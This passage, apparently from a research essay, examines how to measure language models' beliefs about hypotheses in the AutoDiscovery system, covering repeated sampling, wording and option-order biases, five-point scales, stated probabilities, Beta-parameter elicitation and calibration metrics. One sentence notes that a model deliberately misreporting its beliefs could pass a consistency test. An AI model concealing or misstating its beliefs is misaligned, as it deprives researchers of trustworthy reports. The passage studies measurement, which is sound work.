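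The problem persists in 2026 models. Besides the game, Foster asked his six models to make choices at nine stated probabilities between 1% and 99%, and none did so reliably without help. Showing them their earlier choices didn't fix this, but giving them a random-number tool made them much more accurate. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions and concluded that current models lack a working internal mechanism for random sampling. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions an audit of the same size in which 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution when each draw came from a separate request, which is also how AutoDiscovery collects its answers.

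### From sampling to judging

In the sampling studies, a model that always answers A when the prompt asks for 70% A fails to follow its instructions. AutoDiscovery's prompt asks for a verdict, not a proportion, so a model that takes H to be 70% probable can answer "true" every time and still follow the prompt. The sampling studies therefore don't show that models judge hypotheses badly.

They don't directly show that models fail to match when judging, either. Matching could survive without any ability to produce random answers on request, as long as post-training left the token probabilities for "true" and "false" roughly as pretraining had set them. There is also a specific reason not to transfer the numbers. When Jang and colleagues removed the 70/30 instruction and just asked GPT-4o to pick an option, the gap between the two scores fell from 14.75 to 6.5. More than half of the one-sidedness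 was a reaction to the instruction itself, which AutoDiscovery's prompt doesn't contain. (A gap of 6.5 still means odds of about 665 to 1.)

The evidence that post-training tends to sharpen answers still applies, and it makes it less likely that post-training left the token probabilities for "true" and "false" unchanged.

Two experiments come closer to AutoDiscovery's task. In one, Yang and Zhang gave five models a problem from genetics in which a fragment of RNA fits two genes equally well. Another 1,000 fragments have matched only gene A and 1,500 have matched only gene B, and the model must assign the new fragment to one of the two genes. The prompt gives no probability, so the model has to work one out. All five models wrote in their reasoning that they should answer A 40% of the time, but then answered B almost every time. A count of their answers would have put the probability of A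 near 0 instead of 0.40. The task still isn't a pure judgement, because the prompt requires final results that mirror the true activity of the genes, which is why the models' reasoning called for a mix of answers.

In the other experiment, Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a short description of a person, covering traits such as age, education and party, and asked it to answer an opinion survey question as that person on a five-point scale. They repeated each of 100 combinations of person and question 50 times at temperature 1. In 57 combinations all 50 answers were identical, and in 80 a single answer made up more than 90% of the responses. The prompt contained no distribution, so the answers can't be a reaction to one. Real people who fit the same description would disagree far more, but a single person usually has a single opinion, so uniform answers may be a reasonable way to answer as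 that person. Uniform answers in AutoDiscovery are ambiguous in the same way.

Agarwal and colleagues could use the answers they already have to help tell whether the model says "true" at a rate that matches its degree of belief, or says "true" whenever its belief passes a threshold. If the model's beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, matching at temperature 1 would make every count of "true" answers from 0 to 30 equally common, with about 16 hypotheses at each count in a run of 500. A threshold at one half would put about 250 hypotheses at 0 and 250 at 30. Counts clustered near 0 and 30 wouldn't be conclusive, because the model might be sure about most of its hypotheses. To rule that out, an experimenter could use a separate measure of belief, such as a stated probability, to select hypotheses that the model considers about 70% likely, and then count its "true" answers at temperature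 1. A matching model would average 21 out of 30, and a threshold model would say "true" nearly every time.

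## Changing the question: wording, answer scales and stated probabilities

AutoDiscovery uses the same wording in all 30 requests of a batch. Repeating the question reduces the random error in the count, but it doesn't remove any bias caused by the wording, however many requests are sent, because they all share that wording.

Suppose GPT-4o answers "true" 80% of the time when the hypothesis is worded "the femininity of a hurricane's name predicts property damage", and 55% of the time when it is worded "storms with more feminine names do more property damage". Most researchers would test the two statements the same way. An experimenter who used only the first wording and got 24 "true" answers out of 30 would report a 95% interval of 63% to 90%, which excludes the 55% rate for the second wording.

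*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests how wording affects stated probabilities, the numbers a model writes when asked how likely something is. It compares a plain request for a patient's probability of disease with one that also names a scoring rule, squared error, under which an honest answer scores best. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, changing the wording moved the numbers about as much as repeating the same question did. For Llama 4 Scout, it moved them substantially more. An experimenter therefore has to check each model's sensitivity to wording.

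### Option order, negation and a leaning towards "true"

Foster's results suggest that a model with no strong preference may answer "true" just because AutoDiscovery's prompt lists it first. An experimenter can easily guard against this by swapping the order in half of the requests and counting the answers for each order separately. With 30 requests, a model that always picks the first option would answer "true" 15 times, the same total expected from a model that is evenly divided on the hypothesis. The separate counts would reveal the bias, because the model would answer "true" 15 times out of 15 when it is listed first and 0 times out of 15 when it is listed second.

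A model might also lean towards "true" because it tends to agree with any statement. Survey researchers call this tendency acquiescence in people and check for it by asking about both a statement and its opposite. The same check works for a model. If the model answers "true" to H in 24 of 30 requests and to "H is false" in 12 of 30, the shares are 0.80 and 0.40, which add up to 1.20 instead of the 1 expected from consistent answers.

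If the leaning adds the same amount to the log-odds of "true" in both cases, the experimenter can remove it:

corrected log-odds = ½ × [log-odds of "true" for H − log-odds of "true" for not-H]

The two log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41, so the corrected value is 0.90, or a share of 0.71 instead of 0.80. The formula fails when either batch is unanimous, because that batch's log-odds are infinite. The negation also needs care, because a small dataset that shows no clear effect gives little support to either "name femininity predicts damage" or "name femininity does not predict damage".

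A bias towards answering "true" would affect the elicited prior most, because the model then has only the statement to go on. Agarwal and colleagues found in 2025 that more of their surprisals moved from belief to disbelief than from disbelief to belief. The system may propose plausible-sounding hypotheses that then fail, in which case the pattern reflects the model's real expectations. But a tendency to agree with any confident-sounding statement would produce the same pattern. Asking the model about a few hundred of the hypotheses in negated form would help separate the two explanations.

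Models don't treat opposites perfectly symmetrically, even when no hypothesis is involved. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 probability expressions, ten times per expression. The numbers for opposites such as "likely" and "unlikely" should add up to 100, but the models' averages fell 4 points short for that pair and 9 points short for "probable" and "improbable". People's gaps were larger, at 15 and 16 points. These gaps concern the meaning of words, so they don't measure how far a model's verdicts on H and not-H would differ, but they are a reason not to assume that one verdict can be calculated from the other.

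### Sampling across paraphrases

To address the dependence on wording, the experimenter can write several versions of the hypothesis, or have a model write them, and spread the calls across the versions.

The beta-binomial model shows what this gains. It gives each wording its own chance of a "true" answer and assumes that these chances follow a Beta distribution across all the wordings the experimenter might have used. This Beta distribution describes real differences between prompts, unlike the elicited prior, whose width comes from having made a limited number of calls. If its parameters are a and b, the average chance is μ = a/(a + b), and two answers to the same wording have a correlation of

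ρ = 1/(a + b + 1)

The number of "true" answers in n calls with one wording then has a variance of

nμ(1 − μ) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The part before the bracket is the ordinary coin-flip variance. The bracket is the inflation caused by sharing a wording, and dividing by it gives the effective sample size:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 30 calls and a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size is 30/6.8, or about 4.4. So 30 answers to one wording estimate the average across wordings only as precisely as 4.4 answers to separately chosen wordings would. More calls with the same wording barely help, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 here.

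Moderate variation between wordings is enough to produce a correlation of 0.2. If the average chance of a "true" answer is 0.8, that chance has a standard deviation of 0.18 across wordings, and about 8% of wordings get "true" less than half the time.

| Design for 30 calls | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 1 wording, 30 calls | 4.4 |
| 3 wordings, 10 calls each | 10.7 |
| 6 wordings, 5 calls each | 16.7 |
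| 10 wordings, 3 calls each | 21.4 |
| 30 wordings, 1 call each | 30 |

As assumed earlier, the 30 answers are independent draws from the chance of "true" *for that prompt*, and all 30 count in full towards an estimate of that chance. They count as fewer than 30 when someone treats the result as the model's belief in the hypothesis, which shouldn't depend on the phrasing.

The experimenter can estimate the correlation only by using more than one wording. Suppose six wordings get five calls each, and the counts of "true" answers are 5, 5, 4, 5, 1 and 4, which again total 24 out of 30. Comparing the variation between wordings with the variation within them gives a correlation of about 0.43. At that correlation, these 30 answers are equivalent to about 11 independent answers, while 30 answers to a single wording would be equivalent to about 2.2. Six wordings give only a rough estimate, but they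 show that the fifth wording got very different answers from the rest, and an experimenter using a single prompt might have chosen that one.

The experimenter can account for this in the elicited prior by scaling the counts down to the effective sample size. If 24 of 30 answers to one wording are "true" and the correlation is 0.2, the prior changes from Beta(25, 7) to about Beta(4.5, 1.9). The mean falls from 0.78 to 0.71 because the flat starting distribution now counts for more, and the standard deviation rises from 0.07 to 0.17.

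A scientific hypothesis is hard to paraphrase without changing its meaning, because "predicts", "is associated with" and "increases" are different claims. And if the model answers "true" whenever its belief passes a threshold, the share of "true" answers across wordings only measures how many wordings push its belief past that threshold, which still isn't its degree of belief. To measure *changes* in belief, the experimenter should use the same wordings before and after the evidence and compare each one with itself, so that any constant bias from a wording largely cancels out.

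Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, tested how closely models' answers to 92 questions from three opinion surveys matched the spread of people's answers. They compared asking the same question five times at a temperature of 0.7, AutoDiscovery's setting, with asking five paraphrases once each. Averaged over five models, both methods scored 64 out of 100 for closeness to the human answers, so paraphrasing gave no advantage on average with five calls. In individual cases, repeated sampling led by up to about 10 points and paraphrasing by up to about 7. Matching a population's answers is a different goal from measuring a model's own belief, and five calls are too few to tell how much each wording mattered.

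### Five answers instead of two

In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues changed the answers the model could give, while continuing to sample them repeatedly. The five options and their scores are:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| definitely false | 0 |
| maybe false | 0.25 |
| uncertain | 0.5 |
| maybe true | 0.75 |
| definitely true | 1 |

The system adds up the scores and treats the total as the number of "true" answers. If n answers have a total score of S, the elicited prior is Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S).

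The new scale is a clear improvement for a model that always gives its best answer. If such a model's belief is 0.75, it would answer "true" 30 times out of 30 on the old scale, for a prior mean of 0.97. On the new scale it can answer "maybe true" 30 times, which gives Beta(23.5, 8.5) and a mean of 0.73. A fall in belief from 0.95 to 0.55 would not change its yes/no answers, but it could change its answer on the new scale from "definitely true" to "uncertain".

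The five-option scale still has thresholds, now four instead of one. If the model picks the option with the nearest score, the cut-offs are at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. A fall in belief from 0.64 to 0.61 then lowers the average score by 0.25, while a fall from 0.86 to 0.64 doesn't change it. One step on this scale is also just short of the 0.3 that Agarwal and colleagues required for a surprise in June 2026, so if a model gives the same answer in every sample, that answer would have to move two steps to count as a surprise.

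Models may well give the same answer every time. GPT-4o did so in more than half of the cases when Jang and colleagues repeatedly asked it survey questions with a five-point scale. If all 30 answers are identical, the elicited prior can only be one of five distributions, with means of 0.03, 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 and 0.97, and the 29 calls after the first add no information.

Adding up the scores also discards information. All of these batches produce the same prior:

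| 30 answers | Total score | Elicited prior | Standard deviation of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 "uncertain" | 15 | Beta(16, 16) | 0 |
| 15 "maybe true", 15 "maybe false" | 15 | Beta(16, 16) | 0.25 |
| 6 of each of the five answers | 15 | Beta(16, 16) | 0.35 |
| 15 "definitely true", 15 "definitely false" | 15 | Beta(16, 16) | 0.50 |

The top row comes from a model that gives the same moderate answer every time. The bottom row comes from a model that is certain in each reply but contradicts itself between replies, perhaps because different lines of reasoning lead it to opposite conclusions. An experimenter can tell the two cases apart by the standard deviation of the scores.

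The calculation has also lost its statistical justification. In the coin-flip model, Beta(16, 16) follows from 15 heads and 15 tails because each flip has only two possible outcomes. Counting "maybe true" as three-quarters of a success breaks that assumption. For a given average, scores between 0 and 1 vary most when they are all zeros and ones, so the Beta distribution treats graded answers as noisier than they are. After 30 "maybe true" answers, its standard deviation is 0.08 even though the answers are identical, so its width no longer has a clear meaning as sampling error.

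### What "maybe true" is worth

Scoring "maybe true" as 0.75 is appropriate only if the model outputs that answer when its probability for H is about 75%. In ordinary English "maybe" is weaker than that, since a speaker could describe something with a 50% chance of being true as either "maybe true" or "maybe false".

Petridis and colleagues tested "possible" but not "maybe true", which is close in meaning. The models gave "possible" an average of about 51, compared with 37 for people, and disagreed about it more than about any other expression. If "maybe true" meant something similar, a model with a belief of 0.55 might choose it every time, and the method would record a mean of 0.73.

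A model can infer from the other options that "maybe true" means something above one half, because it sits between "uncertain" and "definitely true". But Petridis and colleagues found that models put "certain" almost exactly at 100. If a model treats "definitely" the same way, "maybe true" has to cover everything from just over one half to nearly 1. A score of 0.75 is then the midpoint of a wide range, and evidence that lowers a belief from 0.95 to 0.60 may leave every answer unchanged.

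The meaning of an expression may also shift with the hypothesis. Petridis and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models gave the same expression a higher number when it was attached to a statement they believed, and this effect was much larger than in people. Their own results also varied between models, and asking for an explanation made each model more consistent with itself but increased the differences between models, so one set of scores is unlikely to suit every model.

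An experimenter could measure the scores instead of assuming them. Petridis and colleagues ran a round-trip test in which a model turned a number into a word and then, in a separate request, turned the word back into a number. The newest large models usually returned a number close to the original, while a few models did no better than chance. A similar test for the five answers could describe urns with known contents, such as 60 red balls out of 100, and ask the model to judge the statement "the next ball will be red". The average probability of red across the urns for which the model answers "maybe true" would be a better score for that answer than 0.75, at least for statements about urns. Using the same score for statements about hurricanes or tumours would require a further assumption.

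### Declining to answer

The February revision also added a sixth option, "cannot comment". The system leaves these answers out of the count. Agarwal and colleagues intended "uncertain" for a model that knows of evidence on both sides and "cannot comment" for a model that knows of none.

| 30 answers | Elicited prior | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 "uncertain" | Beta(16, 16) | 0.09 |
| 4 "uncertain", 26 "cannot comment" | Beta(3, 3) | 0.19 |
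| 30 "cannot comment" | Beta(1, 1) | 0.29 |

All three priors have a mean of 0.5, but their widths differ, and the difference now comes from the model's answers. This makes it possible to distinguish balanced evidence from a lack of evidence, which wasn't possible with the yes/no version.

The option works only if the model uses the two answers as Agarwal and colleagues intend. Most people would say "uncertain" when they know nothing about a question, and the word doesn't convey that the evidence is balanced. A model that treats the two answers as synonyms would split its responses between them arbitrarily, and this would affect the width. Even if the model uses both as intended, the width measures how often it declines, and there is no reason that declining half the time should mean having half as much evidence. The number of calls also limits how narrow the prior can be, so a model can't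 indicate that its view rests on the equivalent of 500 observations.

Coins would make a good test, since the experimenter controls the evidence. Before any tosses, a model should answer "cannot comment" to the statement "this coin lands heads more often than tails". After 200 heads in 400 tosses, it should answer "uncertain" or lean towards "false".

Models also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to evidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) removed questions about a person's race, ethnicity, nationality or religion from an experiment after GPT-6.1 Sol refused to answer any of them in a trial run. In social science datasets, AutoDiscovery could record the same reluctance as ignorance. Because the pooled update moves a wide prior more easily than a narrow one, the search would then tend to favour the topics a model avoids.

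### Asking for a number

The simplest alternative to counting answers is to ask the model how likely H is. In their 2025 study, Agarwal and colleagues had human judges rate their belief in each hypothesis on a slider from 0 to 1, but had the model answer only true or false.

| Method | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | A provider that returns them, and a model that answers without reasoning first | Training and prompts can sharpen them, and after reasoning they reflect only one line of thought |
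| One stated probability | One call | Models favour extreme and repeated values, and their decisions may reveal more than the number does |
| Several weighted estimates | A model that can follow a longer format | Small models respond much less to evidence |
| Beta parameters | A definition of θ that the model can apply | The width depends on how well the model judges the strength of its own view |

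Token probabilities work as well with graded answers as with yes/no ones. The average score that repeated sampling would approach is the sum of each option's probability times its score. Token probabilities still measure only the model's tendency to give an answer. If post-training has turned a belief of 0.75 into a token probability of 0.99, reading the probability directly gives the 0.99 more precisely than sampling would, but it doesn't recover the 0.75.

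A stated probability avoids that problem, because the model can write "75%" every time without losing any information. In the survey experiment by Kambhatla and colleagues, answer distributions that the model wrote out in full scored 80 out of 100 for closeness to people's answers, compared with 64 for distributions obtained by counting its repeated answers. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could describe proportions that it couldn't reproduce by sampling. Smolin and Wilder found that, for the most capable models, one stated probability recovers most of the belief they inferred from all their questions.

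A single stated number can still be a poor measurement. Jhang ran the most detailed test of how such numbers behave before and after evidence. Each item had a short description of a scene, a statement about it, and two pieces of news, one making the statement more likely and the other less. In Jhang's opening example, the ground is wet and passers-by hold umbrellas, so it has probably rained. Then the reader learns of a water-splashing festival nearby. The model gave its probability for the statement in separate requests, with and without the news.

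Jhang tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings, using 240 items for two models that ran locally and 120 for the rest. Jhang planned to collect about 23,000 answers in total. In every configuration the stated probabilities moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points.

Many of the numbers were extreme, either 5% or below or 95% or above. This matters for measuring updates because a model that starts at 100% can't go higher, however strong the supporting evidence. Jhang therefore tried a second format, asking the model for five estimates with a weight for each and taking the weighted average. The table shows results for seven configurations. "Movement" is the average shift in the correct direction, in percentage points.

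| Model | Extreme answers, one number | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one number | Change in movement with five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | −7.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | −13.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | −2.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.4% | 4.2% | 17.6 | −2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 38.8% | 22.5% | 26.6 | −2.5 |
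| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 32.3% | 23.3% | 28.3 | −3.7 |

Averaging five estimates reduced the extreme answers in all 15 configurations, but it made the two small models respond much less well to the news. OLMo-2 lost about two-thirds of its response. Both small models also moved in the wrong direction more often, so averaging did more than shrink their responses. The larger models lost a few points at most, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no detectable loss.

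A format that produces fewer extreme answers isn't necessarily more accurate, because some statements really are almost certain. The dataset records only whether each piece of news should raise or lower the probability, and doesn't give a correct probability. The results therefore show that the format changes both the starting probability and the size of the update, but not which format is more accurate.

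How far the result moves also depends on how the experimenter combines the five estimates. In 14 of the 15 configurations, the estimate with the highest weight moved the most, the weighted average less, and the plain average least, so the weights seem to carry information. The exception was OLMo-2, whose weights added up to roughly 1, as instructed, in fewer than a third of its responses. For gpt-oss-120b, the highest-weighted estimate moved 1.7 points more than the single stated probability, while the plain average moved 5.9 points less.

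The spread of the five estimates may partly reflect how firm a belief is, but it also depends heavily on the format of the prompt. In the five configurations that Jhang ran through agent software, the spread narrowed by 10% to 18% after the model learned something new. But when Jhang removed the weights from the prompt for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, the standard deviation of the estimates dropped from 15 and 22 points to 7 and 8. An experimenter who treated the standard deviation as a measure of uncertainty would conclude that removing the weights had made the models more than twice as sure.

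Asking for the probability more than once is still worthwhile for small models. When Jhang asked a second time, the stated probability differed by an average of 9.6 points for Qwen3, 7.7 for OLMo-2 and 2.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol. For a model like GPT-6.1 Sol, a single stated probability repeats to within a few points, while 30 yes/no answers at a yes rate of 0.8 leave an interval 28 points wide. Consistent answers can still be inaccurate, but averaging a few stated probabilities over several wordings looks like a better use of 30 calls than counting yes/no answers to one wording.

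### "You learned" and "someone said"

Jhang also tried two ways of introducing the same news in the prompt. One began "Here is something else you learned", and the other began "Someone said that".

Stated probabilities moved 2 to 9 points less after hearsay in 13 of the 15 configurations. For gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B, the difference was too small or too uncertain to establish. A somewhat smaller move is reasonable because an unnamed person may be wrong, but it should still be in the same direction. In all seven configurations in the table above, more answers moved in the wrong direction after hearsay. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share that did so rose from 7.9% to 12.5%.

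The discount also differed between supporting and opposing news. OLMo-2 raised its probability by 14.4 points after learning supporting news but only 4.7 after hearing it from someone, while its response to opposing news hardly changed. GPT-6.1 Sol discounted supporting news only slightly but opposing news much more, lowering its probability by 24.7 points after learning it and 16.5 after hearing it from someone. In a search for surprises, presenting the evidence as a report would therefore produce fewer confirmations with a model like OLMo-2 and fewer refutations with one like GPT-6.1 Sol.

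AutoDiscovery's evidence consists of program output and an analysis by another agent. Introducing that material with "the experiment found" rather than "an analyst reports" could change the measured surprise even when the data are the same. Kawada and Kellis found a similar dependence on the source. Anyone comparing surprise across systems, or across versions of one system, should use the same introductory wording throughout and publish it with the scores.

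### Asking for the Beta distribution itself

A model can supply the two parameters of a Beta distribution directly. In *LLM-Prior*, Huang (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 short descriptions of what someone believes about a coin and asked it for the α and β that best fit each description.

| Description of the belief | Gemini's answer | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| No information; any bias is equally likely | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 |
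| Quite confident that the coin is fair | Beta(5, 5) | 0.50 |
| Very certain of a strong bias towards heads | Beta(18, 2) | 0.90 |
| Weak suspicion of a slight bias towards heads | Beta(1.6, 1.4) | 0.53 |

The main advantage is that the distribution's width depends on the belief itself. Ignorance and confidence that a coin is fair produce different distributions from one call each, without needing a "cannot comment" option. The update is also ordinary statistics. Huang adds 8 heads and 2 tails to Beta(5, 5) and gets Beta(13, 7), with a mean of 0.65, so the evidence is weighted by the number of tosses. AutoDiscovery's pooled update weights it by the number of calls instead.

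The widths are questionable, however. Beta(5, 5) matches what someone would believe after seeing four heads and four tails, and its 95% interval for the coin's bias runs from 0.21 to 0.79. Few people who called themselves "quite confident" that a coin was fair would accept a one-in-twenty chance that its bias lay outside that range. Gemini's distribution has the right shape but arguably expresses too little confidence, which is the quantity the parameters were meant to capture.

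Huang's descriptions also contained the belief, so Gemini only had to translate it into numbers. AutoDiscovery would need the model to report its own view of a hypothesis and how much evidence that view is worth. Li and colleagues found that models give the same 64 coin tosses very different weights depending on how the prompt presents them, so there is little reason to expect a model to report this weight reliably. Huang also noticed that repeated calls returned slightly different parameters, and suggested sampling several sets and averaging over them.

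The request also has to define θ, or it can lead to the same confusion between a belief and a frequency as the original method. One option is to define θ as the share of reasonable analyses of the dataset that would support H. A model could then answer Beta(2, 2) for an obscure question and Beta(40, 40) for one on which it predicts an even split among analysts.

### What decisions reveal beyond the stated number

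The probability a model states might have little connection to how it behaves. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests for this by comparing the probabilities a model states with the decisions it makes in separate conversations, without assuming anything about what the model values.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of heart disease, and exactly 30 of them have it. When prompted separately for a diagnosis, the model classifies 40 of the patients as having the disease. If 18 of those 40 are ill (45%), compared with 12 of the other 60 (20%), the diagnoses must reflect information about the patients that the stated probability does not.

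The experiment used four medical problems, with 200 cases each and five repetitions. Two used real data about heart disease and diabetes, and two used a paediatric expert's statistical models of feverish and crying children. The language models were GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

The stated probabilities failed the test in all 16 combinations of model and problem. To gauge how much information they missed, the researchers trained one statistical predictor of the true diagnosis on the stated probability alone and another on the probability and the decision. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama. The failures persisted after the researchers rescaled the stated probabilities to match the observed frequencies,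 so overconfidence alone doesn't explain them.

The gap is small on average for the strongest models, as the researchers say, but it varies widely between problems. On fever the decisions added almost nothing for GPT-5, while on heart disease they reduced the error by 10% to 22%, depending on the model, with the largest reduction for DeepSeek R1.

The decisions generally followed the stated probabilities. In nine combinations, the model's choices clearly shifted in a consistent direction as its stated probability rose. Six more were compatible with this pattern but did not establish it, and only Llama on the fever cases clearly broke it. A stated probability that guides choices in this way is a useful measure of belief, even if incomplete.

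Passing both tests would show that some roughly rational agent with the stated belief could have behaved as the model did. It wouldn't prove that the model holds that belief, and a model that deliberately misreported its beliefs might also pass. A model that passes could still be inconsistent in other ways. For example, the probability it gives for a patient should equal the average of the probabilities it would give after learning the patient's age group, weighted by how likely each group is. The models typically broke this rule by more than a simple statistical predictor did, and those whose stated probabilities best matched their decisions weren't reliably better at following it.

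Because the method works with any way of eliciting beliefs, Agarwal and colleagues could apply it to answer counts. They would take all the hypotheses that got 30 "true" answers out of 30, ask the model separately for a stated probability for each, and check whether the hypotheses that the data later supported had received higher probabilities. If so, the model already distinguished between these hypotheses, but the yes/no question did not capture the difference.

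## Calibration against what is true

A belief measurement can meet either of two standards without meeting the other. It is faithful if its number matches the model's own degree of belief, and calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the statements that receive 0.90 are true.

Suppose a model considers each of 20 hypotheses about hurricanes 90% likely, but only 10 are true. A faithful measurement of the model's beliefs gives 0.90 for all 20, which is badly calibrated because the model is overconfident. Someone who knew that half the hypotheses were true could assign 0.50 to each without calling the model, and those numbers would be perfectly calibrated but contain no information about the model.

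An error in a model's beliefs can also cancel an error in measuring them. A cautious model might have a belief of 0.75 in statements that are true 83% of the time. If its token probabilities match its beliefs, sampling at AutoDiscovery's temperature of 0.7 raises the share of "true" answers to 0.83. That share is calibrated even though it differs from the model's belief, so good calibration can't establish that a method measures belief.

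Researchers also differ on what a faithful measurement should match. Smolin and Wilder use the belief they infer from 16 prompts as the standard, without checking which statements are true. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) describes a line of research that calls a model's wording faithful if it reflects how often the same claim appears in the model's own samples. An answer frequency meets that standard by definition, so the standard can't test whether an answer frequency is faithful.

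### Scoring ten statements

Calibration is easier to test than faithfulness because the test requires only the measured numbers and the facts. Suppose a model judges each of ten statements 30 times, and an experimenter knows which statements are true.

| "True" answers out of 30 | Statements | Number actually true |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 3 |
| 28 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |

The model's majority answer is right for seven of the ten statements, but on average 97% of its answers agree with the majority.

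A reliability diagram shows this kind of mismatch. The experimenter sorts the statements into bins by their measured number, then plots the share of true statements in each bin against the bin's average number. A calibrated measurement puts every point on the diagonal. With the usual ten bins of equal width, all the statements here fall into the top and bottom bins. The top bin averages 0.98, but only 0.67 of its statements are true. The bottom bin averages 0.03, but 0.25 of its statements are true.

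Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of statements in each bin:

0.6 × |0.98 − 0.67| + 0.4 × |0.03 − 0.25| = 0.27

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the share of "true" answers and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A false statement adds 1 to the sum if all 30 answers are "true" and 0.87 if 28 are. The Brier score here is 0.275, and nearly all of it comes from the three statements the model got wrong.

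Assigning every statement a probability of 0.5 would give a Brier score of 0.25 and an ECE of zero, so the counts do worse than this constant on both measures. They still help separate true statements from false ones. A randomly chosen true statement has a 78% chance of having a higher count than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half. This probability is the AUROC, which would be 50% for the constant. It depends only on the order of the counts, not their scale.

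A low ECE can be misleading. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that when nearly all of a model's scores are close together, ECE mostly reflects the model's overall accuracy. A model that is 97% confident about everything and right 95% of the time has an ECE of 0.02, but its scores don't help identify its mistakes.

### Agreement among repeated answers

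Many researchers ask a model the same question several times and take the share of responses that agree on an answer as the probability that it is correct. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) compared this measure with stated and token probabilities on nine open reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. They tested 36 combinations of model and dataset, with questions on mathematics, science and general knowledge. To measure agreement, they sampled 100 further responses per question at a temperature of 0.7.

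| Confidence measure | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 100 responses | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Token probabilities, whole response | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Token probabilities, final answer only | 0.296 | 0.297 | 0.622 |
| Stated probability | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |

Agreement did best on all three measures, but it needs far more responses than the other methods, which need only one or two. To make the comparison fair to the stated probability, Zollo and colleagues tried ten prompts for it and kept the one that worked best.

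The experiment by Müller and colleagues is closer to boolean sampling. They collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models on seven datasets of science and mathematics questions. For multiple-choice questions, the model reasoned about each option separately and gave a verdict on whether it was correct. The model did this ten times per option, and the researchers counted the verdicts. These counts tracked correctness well across models and datasets. Stated probabilities mostly took a few high values, and in instruction-tuned models they did not correlate with accuracy, though those from the gpt-oss models did somewhat better on hard questions.

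Earlier work also found poor results for stated probabilities. Jhang cites 2024 research in which they mostly fell between 80% and 100% and were mostly multiples of 5. These results are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding that the most capable models state their beliefs fairly well, because a model can accurately state an overconfident belief. The studies also tested different models.

AutoDiscovery also counts repeated answers, but its GPT-4o version more closely resembles P(True), another measure that Müller and colleagues tested. In P(True), the model labels its own earlier answer true or false, and the experimenter reads the token probability of "true". For many models, this probability was close to 1 whether or not the answer was correct. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) lists a sampled version of P(True), which counts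 "True" responses over repeated runs.

The count of GPT-4o's 30 one-word verdicts is of this kind, so it probably has the same weakness as P(True). The favourable results come from models that reason afresh before each answer, as o4-mini and GPT-5-mini do, so their samples can differ for substantive reasons. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated ones, or the reverse, so a result for one measure doesn't carry over to another.

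### Post-training, reasoning and difficulty

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why answer frequencies are sometimes calibrated. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Making that answer slightly less likely on all such questions would improve the model's predictions of text, and pretraining tends to make improvements this simple. The argument holds only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how often it will give each answer.

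They tested this in over 650 experiments, sampling 50 responses per question at temperature 1. Nearly all the models with only pretraining were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. Post-trained models were often overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the pretrained version and the one trained on example answers were better calibrated than the one trained further on preferences between answers, which suggests that preference training contributed to the overconfidence.

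Reasoning also worsened calibration, as the explanation predicts, because a model can't predict its final answer to a hard problem before working it out. Pretrained models that reasoned about mathematics were *under*confident. Their most common answer to school-level problems was almost always right, but it led the other answers by only a small margin because many attempts went wrong. If hypothesis judgements behave the same way, 18 "true" answers out of 30 could be much stronger evidence for H than a share of 0.60 suggests.

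These results are less favourable to post-trained models than those of Müller and colleagues, which may partly be because the studies used different statistics. Müller and colleagues' main comparison uses the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be high even when every confidence score is too high. The tasks also differed. Nakkiran and colleagues counted freely written answers, whereas Müller and colleagues counted verdicts on given options. Zollo and colleagues' results suggest that the subject matters too, since agreement had an ECE of 0.037 on mathematics but 0.144 on science and general knowledge.

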